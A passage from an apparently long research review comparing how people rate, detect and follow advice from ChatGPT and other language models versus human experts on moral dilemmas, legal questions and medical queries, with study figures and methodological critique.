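| Follow-up, no arguments | ChatGPT | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

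The advice reversed the majority verdict in every row of the table, and adding arguments did not increase its influence. It had less influence in all three comparisons when it was attributed to ChatGPT. In 2023 the difference was 17 points and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The differences in the follow-up were not reliable, and the switch version showed no sign of a difference. These results support a weaker conclusion than the one Krügel and colleagues drew from the first experiment, that the effect was almost the same whether or not people knew the advice came from ChatGPT. Knowing the source may weaken such advice somewhat, but it clearly doesn't protect people from it.

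In the 2023 experiment, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure alone doesn't show that they were wrong. Suppose 44% of people would approve of pushing the stranger if they had no advice. ChatGPT's advice could then produce the 63% and 25% in the table by changing the minds of 19 people in every 100, and the other 81 would be right to say that it had made no difference.

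The better evidence is what participants said they would have decided without advice. The advice was assigned at random, so the groups should have given similar answers. But those who read advice in favour of the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. Participants more readily saw this weakness in others, since only 67% thought other people would have made the same judgment without advice.

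The 2023 results come from the 767 participants (41%) who could afterwards identify both the adviser and its recommendation. That restriction makes sense in a test of what people do when they know the source, but people who pay little attention to advice are probably also more likely to forget it, so the effect on an ordinary reader may be smaller. ChatGPT has also changed since then. Krügel and colleagues note in the follow-up that it came to recognise the trolley problem and stopped taking sides. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the total good, from one version to the next. The position a reader adopts from ChatGPT may therefore be one that its next version no longer gives.

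More recent experiments use problems that people might ask a chatbot about. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had GPT-4o write short advice on six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. The researchers told some of their 189 British participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional philosopher. Answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option on a 100-point scale after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The named source made no clear difference, although participants rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100).

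Because the study had so few participants, the estimated difference between the two labels has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, nearly as large as the effect of the advice. The study could therefore have missed a moderate label effect. But the same general pattern appears in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), where 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, yet tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

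In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people tried out a chatbot before it advised them on a moral dilemma. The researchers had set it up to give some of them useless answers during the trial. For example, it advised one person who asked about lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Participants who got useless answers trusted the chatbot much less than those who had used a good version, but its later moral advice influenced both groups about equally.

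An obvious flaw in the advice itself did matter. In a final experiment with 663 people, a recommendation to act selfishly was as effective without reasons as with good ones. When the chatbot gave absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated, answers moved about seven points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

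### When suspicion lowers agreement

The studies differ partly in how readers formed their beliefs about the source. In Garcia and colleagues' study, readers judged the source for themselves, so they may have agreed less with suspected AI answers partly because they attributed answers they disliked to a machine. Assigning the source at random rules out this explanation, and any remaining difference in how people respond depends largely on what researchers ask them to do.

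An AI label most clearly lowers people's opinion of the AI when they judge the adviser or compare it with a human, as when readers chose between GPT-4 and Appiah. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants also rated the same ChatGPT advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic if they thought it was written by ChatGPT rather than another online worker. The label has a smaller effect, or none that the experiments could detect, when people use advice to settle a question of their own, as in the trolley and laptop dilemmas. Landes and colleagues' first experiment is the most direct evidence for this distinction because it measured both responses. Participants who thought the advice came from the philosopher rated their adviser as more reliable than those who thought it came from ChatGPT, but there was no reliable difference in how much the advice influenced the two groups.

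An adviser labelled as AI doesn't always get lower ratings than a human. In the donation conversations, people who knew they were talking to ChatGPT still rated it above the human advisers. Those advisers were ordinary participants, not experts, and wrote their own messages, so ChatGPT could get higher ratings by giving better advice. *Me vs. the machine?* attached its labels to identical text, so ChatGPT could not get higher ratings that way.

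## Legal advice from a chatbot and from lawyers

Questions about a traffic ticket or a tenancy often have an agreed answer, unlike most moral dilemmas, and someone who acts on a wrong answer can lose money or a home. Schneiders and colleagues ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 people in the UK. Their paper's title states that lay people can distinguish LLMs from lawyers "but still Favour Advice from an LLM". The experiments reasonably support both claims, but the evidence for each comes from different participants.

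### Eighteen cases and three lawyers

The fence dispute described earlier was one of 18 cases, six each in traffic, planning and property law. The researchers based them on questions from r/LegalAdviceUK, a Reddit forum. One unpaid lawyer in each area answered the questions without seeing ChatGPT-4o's answers. Two of the lawyers came from the researchers' personal networks, and the traffic lawyer was one of the paper's authors.

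In one traffic case, someone's father got stuck at a speed bump and blocked the road, then ran off when an angry driver banged on his windscreen. He received a ticket under section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated the questioner's name for the law and explained that it forbids causing an unnecessary obstruction. It added that the father's fear of the other driver might help his defence, and recommended collecting witness statements or CCTV footage and seeing a solicitor.

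The lawyer first tried to work out which law the ticket referred to, and settled on section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to breach a traffic order covering a particular road. If such an order was in force, the father could be fined up to £1,000, though probably much less if he could prove what had happened. The lawyer also told him to see a solicitor.

The two answers differ on what the father did wrong, and a lay reader cannot easily tell which is right. ChatGPT's is probably more comfortable to act on, because it answers the question as asked and offers a defence.

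Each participant read one answer to each case, nine from ChatGPT and nine from the lawyers, and the researchers balanced which answers went to whom. The preference they measured is therefore a difference between average ratings, not a choice between ChatGPT's answer and a lawyer's answer to the same question.

### Ratings with and without labels

In the first experiment, 100 people rated the answers on the nine-point confidence scale, half of them with the source printed above each case.

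| Adviser | Source hidden | Source shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 7.23 | 7.42 | +0.19 |
| Lawyers | 6.74 | 7.30 | +0.56 |
| ChatGPT's lead | 0.49 | 0.12 | −0.37 |

Without labels, ChatGPT's lead was statistically significant (d = 0.55). Here d is the average lead divided by the standard deviation of the individual leads. If those leads follow a bell curve, a d of 0.55 means that about seven people in ten rated ChatGPT higher on average, and three in ten rated the lawyers higher. With labels, the remaining lead of 0.12 was not significant.

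The labels narrowed the gap by raising the lawyers' rating. ChatGPT's rating also rose slightly when people learned where the advice came from, but by an amount well within chance. Based on the published standard deviations, the lawyers' rise has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way, so it is probably real but could be small. This looks like human favouritism with no sign of AI aversion. It resembles what happened when Meincke and colleagues put Appiah's name on his answers, but is more one-sided.

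The researchers suspect that people feel they ought to trust a lawyer, but another explanation is also possible. A reader who can't judge the law directly has good reason to be more confident in a paragraph after learning that a lawyer wrote it, because lawyers can lose their licence and reputation, and clients can sue them for negligence.

However, the evidence that the labels changed ChatGPT's lead is weak. The test comparing its lead in the two groups gave p = .04, just under the usual cut-off of .05. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor for ChatGPT's lead without labels was about 90, meaning that the data were about 90 times as likely if the lead was real as if it wasn't. The Bayes factor for the change in the lead was only about 1.6, which is hardly evidence either way. The researchers had not registered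 a plan for this experiment in advance, and they did not repeat the labelled condition.

The second experiment repeated the unlabelled comparison with 78 new people, and ChatGPT's answers again scored higher, by 7.08 to 6.82 (d = 0.37). The lead was about half as large as before. The registered plan was for 50 people, but the first 50 were so unbalanced by gender that the researchers recruited 29 more, one of whom they excluded. When the two unlabelled groups are pooled, ChatGPT is roughly a third of a point ahead. Both advisers scored around 7, so participants were fairly confident about acting on a single paragraph of legal advice from either source.

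*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) provides stronger evidence that labels matter in law, because its experiment changed only the label. Lawyers and law students rated the correctness of the same two documents at 4.69 on average when they were labelled as written by a human and 4.21 when labelled as written by an AI. The gap was 0.62 points for students and 0.31 for lawyers, so the people with more legal experience seem to have relied on the label less.

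### What the paper's title rests on

The AUC of 0.59 came from the 110 people in the third experiment, who had not rated any of the advice. The paper's title can be true of individuals only if the people who did rate the advice also had some sense of who wrote it.

Before the rating began, the researchers told all the legal raters that lawyers had written some of the advice and an LLM the rest, and explained what an LLM was. Readers in the student study had no such warning. The legal raters may well have suspected while reading that certain answers came from the LLM, but the researchers didn't ask them about this, and with an AUC of 0.59 many of those suspicions would have been wrong.

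Participants in the rating and detection experiments also read slightly different texts. Three of ChatGPT's 18 answers originally opened with phrases such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers kept these phrases in the rating experiments but cut them from the detection experiment, where they could have misled people about the source. Some raters who saw no source labels may therefore have given ChatGPT credit for being a lawyer. On these three answers, raters who saw labels would have read that the advice came from an LLM and then seen it open with a phrase such as "As a lawyer".

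These phrases can't plausibly explain the whole preference. Suppose people rated ChatGPT's other 15 answers exactly as highly as the lawyers'. The three answers are a sixth of ChatGPT's total, so each would need six times the average lead to produce the result alone:

- First experiment: 6.74 + (6 × 0.49) = 9.7, which is off the top of the scale.
- Second experiment: 6.82 + (6 × 0.26) = 8.4, which is possible but very high.

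The three answers could still have added a little to the lead. The researchers published the individual ratings, so anyone could recalculate it without them.

It's less clear why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. Its answers were shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170. But in the moral study, readers preferred GPT-4's passages, which were longer than the students', so a simple preference for shorter or longer answers can't explain both results.

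ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a readability score that rises with longer sentences and more long words, while the lawyers' averaged 57. A score of 60 counts as very difficult. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have confused complexity with quality. The difference could also have helped people identify the source. ChatGPT's lowest score was 60 and the lawyers' highest was 65, so sorting by Lix alone would have separated most of the texts. Participants did far worse, perhaps because they missed the difference or took dense prose as a sign that a lawyer had written the answer.

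Another possible explanation is tone. Schneiders and colleagues point out that lawyers hedge to protect themselves and their clients, while LLMs often sound overconfident. In one property case, a landlord had verbally agreed to let a tenant keep a dog but was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT said the spoken consent might have waived or varied the clause if there was evidence of it, and suggested contacting a housing charity such as Shelter. The lawyer called a similar argument "a hard argument to make", cited a Supreme Court ruling that could defeat it, and explained how it might still succeed. The lawyer's answer, as printed, also mentions two legal avenues but describes only one.

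The researchers asked about confidence, so their question may have favoured whichever adviser expressed fewer doubts. A tenant, for example, could learn more from the lawyer's answer and still feel less confident acting on it.

### Whether the advice is right

Nobody checked the advice for accuracy, so the ratings can't show whether people were too confident in ChatGPT. The closest check on the same model comes from the law firm Allens, which asked several LLMs 30 questions about Australian law, three times each. GPT-4o averaged at least 8 out of 10 on only six questions. OpenAI's o1 matched that total, and no model beat it.

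*The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)*, by the law firm Linklaters, tested AI models on 50 hard questions of the kind a client might bring to a specialist with two years' experience. The firm found that o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 were more accurate than earlier models and made up fewer citations. It still advised against using such tools for English-law advice without expert supervision, according to the Law Gazette.

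AI products did better than lawyers in a larger test the same year. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers from a US law firm had two weeks to answer about 200 legal research questions, using any tools except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025). The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI notes that their shorter answers may have lost marks by leaving out points in the reference answer.

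In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), sixteen US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions that a student might ask about contract law. They then judged 2,918 comparisons between human and AI answers without knowing the source, and preferred the AI answer 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. Differences in length or structure can't explain the result, because the researchers had matched the AI answers to the human ones on both, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*.

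This makes laypeople's preference for ChatGPT look less like a mistake than it did in 2024, at least for current models. But explaining contract law to a student is in one respect easier than advising a client, because the student's question usually contains everything needed to answer it.

People with a real legal problem may leave out the facts that decide it. In a pilot study for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese undergraduates read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts had marked as important to the dispute, while the other eight included 68.1% in messages nearly as long. The sample is tiny, but the same problem arose in the speed bump case, where the lawyer noticed that the question didn't make clear whether the father was driving a car. Tests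 that use questions written by lawyers will miss errors of this kind.

The consumer organisation Which? put 40 everyday questions, some of them legal, to six AI tools, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Its experts found that some of the advice was inaccurate, unclear or risky to follow.

### What people say they want and what they do

In surveys, most people say they want a lawyer as their adviser. Robin AI, which sells legal AI, surveyed 4,152 people in the US and UK. Artificial Lawyer's *General Public Don’t (Yet) Want Legal AI On Its Own* reports that 69% preferred a traditional lawyer and another 27% preferred a lawyer who uses AI as a support tool. On average, respondents wanted a 57% discount before they would choose an AI system over a human lawyer.

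Respondents' answers varied widely with the task. About 49% would let AI review a rental agreement and 46% would let it challenge a parking ticket, but only 17% would use it for a divorce and 11% for a criminal defence. *A survey of lay people's willingness to generate legal advice* (Seabrooke, Schneiders and colleagues, 2024) also found that people saw LLMs as more valuable for tenancy and tax law than for divorce or civil disputes. Schneiders and colleagues used that survey to choose traffic, planning and property law for their experiments, because people were especially willing to consult an LLM about them. ChatGPT's lead might be smaller, or absent, in a custody dispute.

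Many people trust chatbots on legal matters, but they trust lawyers more. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), and 69% trusted LLMs at least somewhat for legal information. Experts, online search, and friends and family all scored higher. The respondents came from an online survey platform and 93% of them had used an LLM, so the general public may be warier.

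For *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, the legal charity JUSTICE and its research partners surveyed 3,287 people in the UK, of whom 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. Of those, 233 (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on it alone. Chatbot users consulted an average of 3.7 sources, against 1.9 for everyone else, and some used the chatbot to check up on their own solicitor. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), either because the chatbot took the solicitor's place or because people who couldn't get a solicitor turned to a chatbot.

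People can consult several sources without checking what the chatbot said. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI on their own legal problems. In 17.3% of the posts, the writer described checking the advice independently, for example against a statute, with a professional or with a second chatbot. In 19.6% of the discussions, the writer asked other Reddit users about the advice while there was still time to change course. Most posts mentioned neither. Some of those writers may have checked without saying so, and people who post about their legal problems on Reddit are unlikely to be typical clients.

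*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton thesis, reports the experiment closest to real use, with more than 900 participants. About 21% had already asked a chatbot for legal advice, and the vast majority of them found it credible and acted on it. Participants read a legal scenario, said what they would do, and then discussed it with a chatbot. Some had first seen a weak, medium or strong warning about chatbots, and others a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam. None of these messages significantly changed how much participants trusted the advice, though the stronger warnings may have had a small effect. Participants knew throughout that they were consulting a machine, but they had no lawyer's answer to compare with the chatbot's.

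## Medical answers read without a label

Several studies of medical advice borrow their design from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). Ayers and colleagues drew 195 patient questions at random from a social media forum where physicians answer strangers, and had ChatGPT-3.5 answer the same questions. Clinicians who didn't know the source of the answers preferred ChatGPT's 78.6% of the time, according to the systematic review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026). The clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against 4.6% of the physicians'.

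Those raters had medical training, unlike most people who ask chatbots health questions. Later studies tested whether lay readers share the preference, can tell who wrote an answer, and notice when it is wrong.

### Answers that physicians had sorted by accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, tested all three with 300 lay participants. The details here come from the 2024 preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The researchers took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and had a version of GPT-3 that predates ChatGPT answer the same questions. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". Answers with at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and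 the rest as low. This put 56% of the answers in the high group and 44% in the low group. An answer with one "yes" and three "maybes" scores 9, so the low group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones.

The participants were in three groups of 100. Each person read ten answers from a pool of 30 by doctors and 60 by GPT-3, of which 30 were accurate and 30 less accurate. One group guessed the source of each answer. The 98 members who passed the screening correctly identified 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the accurate AI answers and 50% of the less accurate ones. That gives an AUC of about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Yet their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

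A second group rated the answers without a label, and 96 of them passed the screening.

| Readers' judgment | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share saying yes) | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (1–5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

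The accurate AI answers scored reliably higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness. The less accurate AI answers did not differ significantly from the doctors' on any of the three. Readers were about equally willing to follow all three kinds of answer.

Readers preferred the machine's answers when they were unlabelled, but couldn't tell which ones were the machine's. Different people did the guessing and the rating, as in the legal study, but that matters less here because if readers as a group can't recognise the machine's answers, recognition can't explain why they rate them highly.

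More importantly, readers rated answers only a little lower when accuracy was low. They rejected only 13% of the answers that physicians had doubted, compared with 19% of the doctors' own answers. One patient had asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed", which would not warn a patient that a doctor had ruled it out.

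Clarity might explain the preference. Some of the doctors' answers read like hurried notes, with misspellings and missing words, and readers found them harder to understand. Length can't explain it, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

Shekar and colleagues' warning that people may follow harmful advice goes somewhat further than their data. Readers only imagined being the patient, so their readiness to follow an answer is not actual deference. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and strength, but not harm. They also knew they were judging AI answers, which may have made them stricter. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. The experiment therefore shows that readers gave inaccurate AI answers nearly as much credit as accurate ones, but not that they preferred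 worse advice to better.

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) did look at harm, using 100 questions from an online platform for patients and a newer model, ChatGPT-4. Richter and colleagues report that 64 patients who didn't know the source found ChatGPT's answers more useful than the physicians' (4.04 against 2.98 out of 5). Physicians considered a small number of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but the patients didn't notice the danger and rated these answers highly too. However, the human experts had made more harmful suggestions than ChatGPT, and physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more correct. A patient who chose ChatGPT in this study would therefore usually have chosen well, even without recognising which answers were safe.

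### Advice columns judged by mental health clinicians

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) tested whether 43 licensed Swedish psychologists and psychotherapists could spot AI-written advice in their own field. They used six readers' letters to the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, each with the published reply from a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist. GPT-4 wrote an alternative reply to each letter. The researchers gave it twenty other columns as reference material, told it to imitate a professional psychologist's style, and afterwards removed giveaways such as bullet points.

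The clinicians rated 208 replies in 104 pairs and guessed who wrote each one. They were right 45% of the time, no different from chance. The table sorts their ratings first by the real author and then by the author they guessed.

| Rating (1–5) | AI | Expert | Believed to be AI | Believed to be expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
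| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

GPT-4 was reliably ahead on emotional empathy (sharing the letter-writer's feelings) and motivational empathy (the drive to respond to them helpfully). Its leads on scientific quality and on cognitive empathy (understanding the writer's point of view) could be due to chance.

The clinicians' preferences differed far more by believed author than by actual author. They preferred the reply they took for the expert's 94% of the time, whoever had written it. This is compatible with a small lead for GPT-4. If they took exactly one reply in each pair for the expert's and were right 45% of the time, they would have mistaken GPT-4's reply for the expert's in 55% of pairs. At the 94% preference rate, GPT-4 would then win about 54% of the choices.

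The researchers call the pattern a bias toward experts. But as in Garcia and colleagues' study of moral dilemmas, the clinicians may have disliked a reply first and then attributed it to a machine.

The study is also small. The researchers had planned for at least 64 participants but stopped early for lack of time and money. One columnist wrote about two-thirds of the expert replies in the test, so the comparison is largely between GPT-4 and that person.

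### When readers recognise the machine

In some medical studies, the same people rated the answers and identified which ones came from AI at a rate better than chance. These studies come closest to testing whether someone can recognise AI advice and still prefer it, though most are very small.

The smallest study, *Doctor AI?* (Moore, Magnante and colleagues, 2024), is a pilot with a single rater. Three clinical neuropsychologists and ChatGPT-3.5 each answered five questions that older patients and their families often ask, such as how to help someone with dementia stay at home. The researchers told ChatGPT to match the average length of the clinicians' answers. A fourth neuropsychologist, who didn't know the sources, rated all the answers and picked out ChatGPT's on four of the five questions. Random guessing among four answers would do that well less than 2% of the time.

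ChatGPT averaged 4.6 out of 5 overall, and the three clinicians averaged 4.3, 4.2 and 3.9. ChatGPT also led on the four questions where the rater suspected it, averaging 4.5 against about 4.35 for the best clinician. The rater gave unflattering reasons for these suspicions. One answer seemed to contain "internet information", another was a bit more general than the rest, and a third relied on online resources that patients might struggle to use. The third answer still got the highest score for its question.

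Robinson, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology*, asked five men aged 56 to 82 to judge answers to twenty questions about an enlarged prostate. Four urologists and two chatbots based on GPT-4 had answered each question. The men knew that the answers came from both physicians and chatbots, but not how many of each. They ranked the six answers to each question from 1 (most preferred) to 6. The chatbots' average rank was 2.6, compared with 3.9 for the urologists.

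The five men identified the source correctly 59% of the time. They would have scored 67% by calling every answer human, since urologists had written four out of six. The paper treats that 67% as the score expected from guessing, which makes the men look worse than chance. They labelled 54% of the chatbots' answers and 39% of the urologists' as a chatbot's, so their AUC was about 0.58. That is close to the 0.59 in the legal study, but here the same people who judged the source also preferred the chatbots' answers. They also gave better ranks to answers they believed were human. With only five men, the result is suggestive at most.

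Specialists recognised AI answers more often in Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*. Radiation oncologists at European hospitals collected questions from their daily work. Three senior experts and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model that a hospital can run on its own computers, answered fifty of them. The physicians who had asked the questions correctly identified 72% of the model's answers and 78% of the experts' (AUC 0.75). They showed no clear preference for or against the model's answers, rating them 3.38 out of 5 and the experts' 3.63, a difference within the range of chance. They considered 16% of the model's answers potentially harmful, against 13% of the experts'.

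*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines with those of ChatGPT-3.5. Doctors and medical students had sent the questions, nearly all about a particular patient, to an advice service at Hannover Medical School. Three evaluators recognised ChatGPT's answers in 99 to 100% of cases and preferred the physicians' answers in 97 to 100%. They found factual errors in 33 to 56% of ChatGPT's answers, one of which described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and in 6 to 17% of the physicians' answers.

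The evaluators were also co-authors of the paper and knew in practice which answers came from the machine, so some bias is possible, but it is unlikely to explain such a gap. The service's staff typically spent 30 minutes to two hours on an answer, and a senior physician approved each one, so this was a much tougher comparison than one with a doctor replying on a public forum. ChatGPT-3.5 was also a weak model by later standards, and it had to answer in German.

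In all these studies except the urology one, the raters were medical professionals, who could judge the content better than lay readers can. Their preferences seem to have depended more on how good the answers were than on whether they recognised the AI's answers.

### How common the preference is

Richter and colleagues reviewed ten studies published between 2023 and early 2025. Six compared the empathy of AI and physician answers directly, and AI scored significantly higher in five of them. In a pooled analysis of the four studies with comparable figures, AI led by about one standard deviation on average, though the size of the lead varied a good deal between studies. At least five of the ten studies hid the source from the raters, but in some of the others patients knew who had written what, so the results do not reflect only blind preferences.

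The review also includes results that don't favour AI:

- In a Chinese study of questions about autism, evaluators found ChatGPT more empathetic but the physicians more useful. They preferred the physicians' answer 46.9% of the time, ChatGPT's 34.9% and that of ERNIE Bot, a Chinese model, about 18%. Physicians were the most popular single source, although the two chatbots together took slightly over half of the choices.
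- In a study of inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT-3.5 and specialist physicians were level on empathy, at 3.98 and 3.95 out of 5. On excerpts from consultations with several exchanges, ChatGPT did worse.

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, which used messages from cancer patients, trust in the replies varied greatly with the type of question. When the messages asked for general education, a panel of patients gave one of the two lowest trust ratings to about 22% of the physicians' replies and about the same share of the chatbot's. When the messages concerned treatment decisions, the panel gave those ratings to 7% of the physicians' replies and 49% of the chatbot's. Treatment decisions depend on the details of one person's case, as did most of the questions in Hannover.

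Many comparisons also set a long AI answer against a short human one. In Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, 224 people in Germany read two replies to one question from a health forum. A physiotherapist had given general advice in about 55 words, while ChatGPT-4 had written about 290 words in three numbered sections with detailed exercises. About 86% of participants rated ChatGPT's reply higher for empathy, and a similar share found it easier to understand. The largest difference was in ratings of whether the reply was a suitable length. Everyone read the physiotherapist's reply first. The survey didn't ask who had written either reply, so it didn't test whether participants could recognise the AI's.

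Length alone doesn't explain which answers people prefer. Shekar and colleagues found a preference even though the answers were of similar length, and in Hannover ChatGPT's answers were more than twice as long as the service's and lost almost every time. But a short reply can seem careless. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 questions from Ayers and colleagues' study. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each answer rated how hurried it seemed, from 1 to 3. The physicians' answers averaged 2.42 and ChatGPT's 1.11. ChatGPT's answers also contained more reassurance and acknowledged the patient's feelings more often. The researchers then showed single answers to 1,454 lay people, who rated ChatGPT's as more empathetic whichever author the page named.

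Part of the AI's lead in such studies therefore reflects how little time doctors give strangers online. The same limit applies to a test of newer models by Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. They took 50 health questions from Reddit and had four doctors rate answers by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and users the forum lists as physicians. The researchers caution that they included those users' replies as examples of what people find online, not as a measure of what physicians can do.

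## Labelled medical advice for patients and physicians

People who read an unlabelled medical answer in an experiment can judge it only by its text. Patients who write to their own clinic usually assume that their doctor or a nurse will reply, but this may no longer be true. Answering patients' electronic messages takes so much of doctors' time that it contributes to burnout, and medical record software companies have begun adding language models to draft replies.

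Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested how patients respond to such drafts and to a notice that an AI wrote them. In late 2023 they invited 2,511 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in North Carolina, and 1,455 took part. Over three weeks, participants received three invented exchanges between a patient and a clinic. The researchers varied three features of each exchange:

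- **Topic.** The patient asked for a prescription refill, asked about a drug's side effect, or asked about a scan that showed a possible cancer.
- **Real author.** Physicians wrote one reply to each message in the way they normally would. GPT-3.5 wrote the other, and physicians checked it for accuracy and changed very little.
- **Label.** The page attributed the reply to a human, attributed it to an AI, or gave no author.

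The researchers made 18 versions, one for each combination of these features. Some participants therefore read GPT-3.5's reply under a human label, or a physician's reply under an AI label. The researchers could then measure the effect of the text separately from the effect of the label.

### The AI's text and the AI's label

On five-point scales, participants were 0.30 points more satisfied with GPT-3.5's replies than with the physicians', found them 0.28 points more useful and felt 0.43 points more cared for. The AI label lowered satisfaction, but by less than GPT-3.5's text raised it.

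| Comparison | Difference in satisfaction | Share of ratings that were satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's text against physicians' text | +0.30 | 85.0% against 75.6% |
| AI label against human label | −0.13 | 78.0% against 82.0% |
| AI label against no label | −0.09 | 78.0% against 81.0% |

According to the paper's abstract, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when the disclosed author was an AI than when it was a human. This figure compares the two labels, averaged over both kinds of text, so it does not show that patients prefer a physician's message once they know who wrote what, as the abstract might suggest. An AI reply labelled as AI should still score higher than a physician's reply labelled as human, by about 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points.

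A clinic would probably start instead with physicians writing their own replies, without a label. Based on the same figures, switching to AI drafts without disclosing it would raise satisfaction by 0.30 points. Labelling the drafts as AI would reduce that gain by about three-tenths, to 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 points.

These calculations assume that the AI label is about equally damaging to any text it is attached to. Cavalier and colleagues found no evidence that its effect differs between texts, although they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to show a difference. The label's effect also didn't vary reliably by topic. They had expected patients to accept AI more readily for a refill than for a possible cancer, and they suggest that patients don't yet have enough experience of medical AI to make such distinctions.

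The advantage of the AI text is less certain than its margin of error (0.23 to 0.37 points) implies, because the 18 versions contain only six texts, or three pairs of replies. GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed, and physicians with more time might have done as well. The label effect is less vulnerable to this problem because the same six texts appeared under every label. Both results come from people who were reading someone else's messages and were older and better educated than the committee members who didn't respond.

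Cavalier and colleagues also suggest that patients don't show automation bias, a tendency to trust automated recommendations even when another source is more accurate. Patients' lower satisfaction with replies labelled as AI is evidence against a general preference for machines. But physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy, so the experiment couldn't show whether patients would trust a wrong one.

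### Identical advice under three labels

An earlier paper, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), seems to have found the opposite in two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants all read the same four short exchanges, about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. The researchers told one group that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had produced them together. Only the third group was told the truth, since ChatGPT-3.5 had drafted the answers and a physician had edited them.

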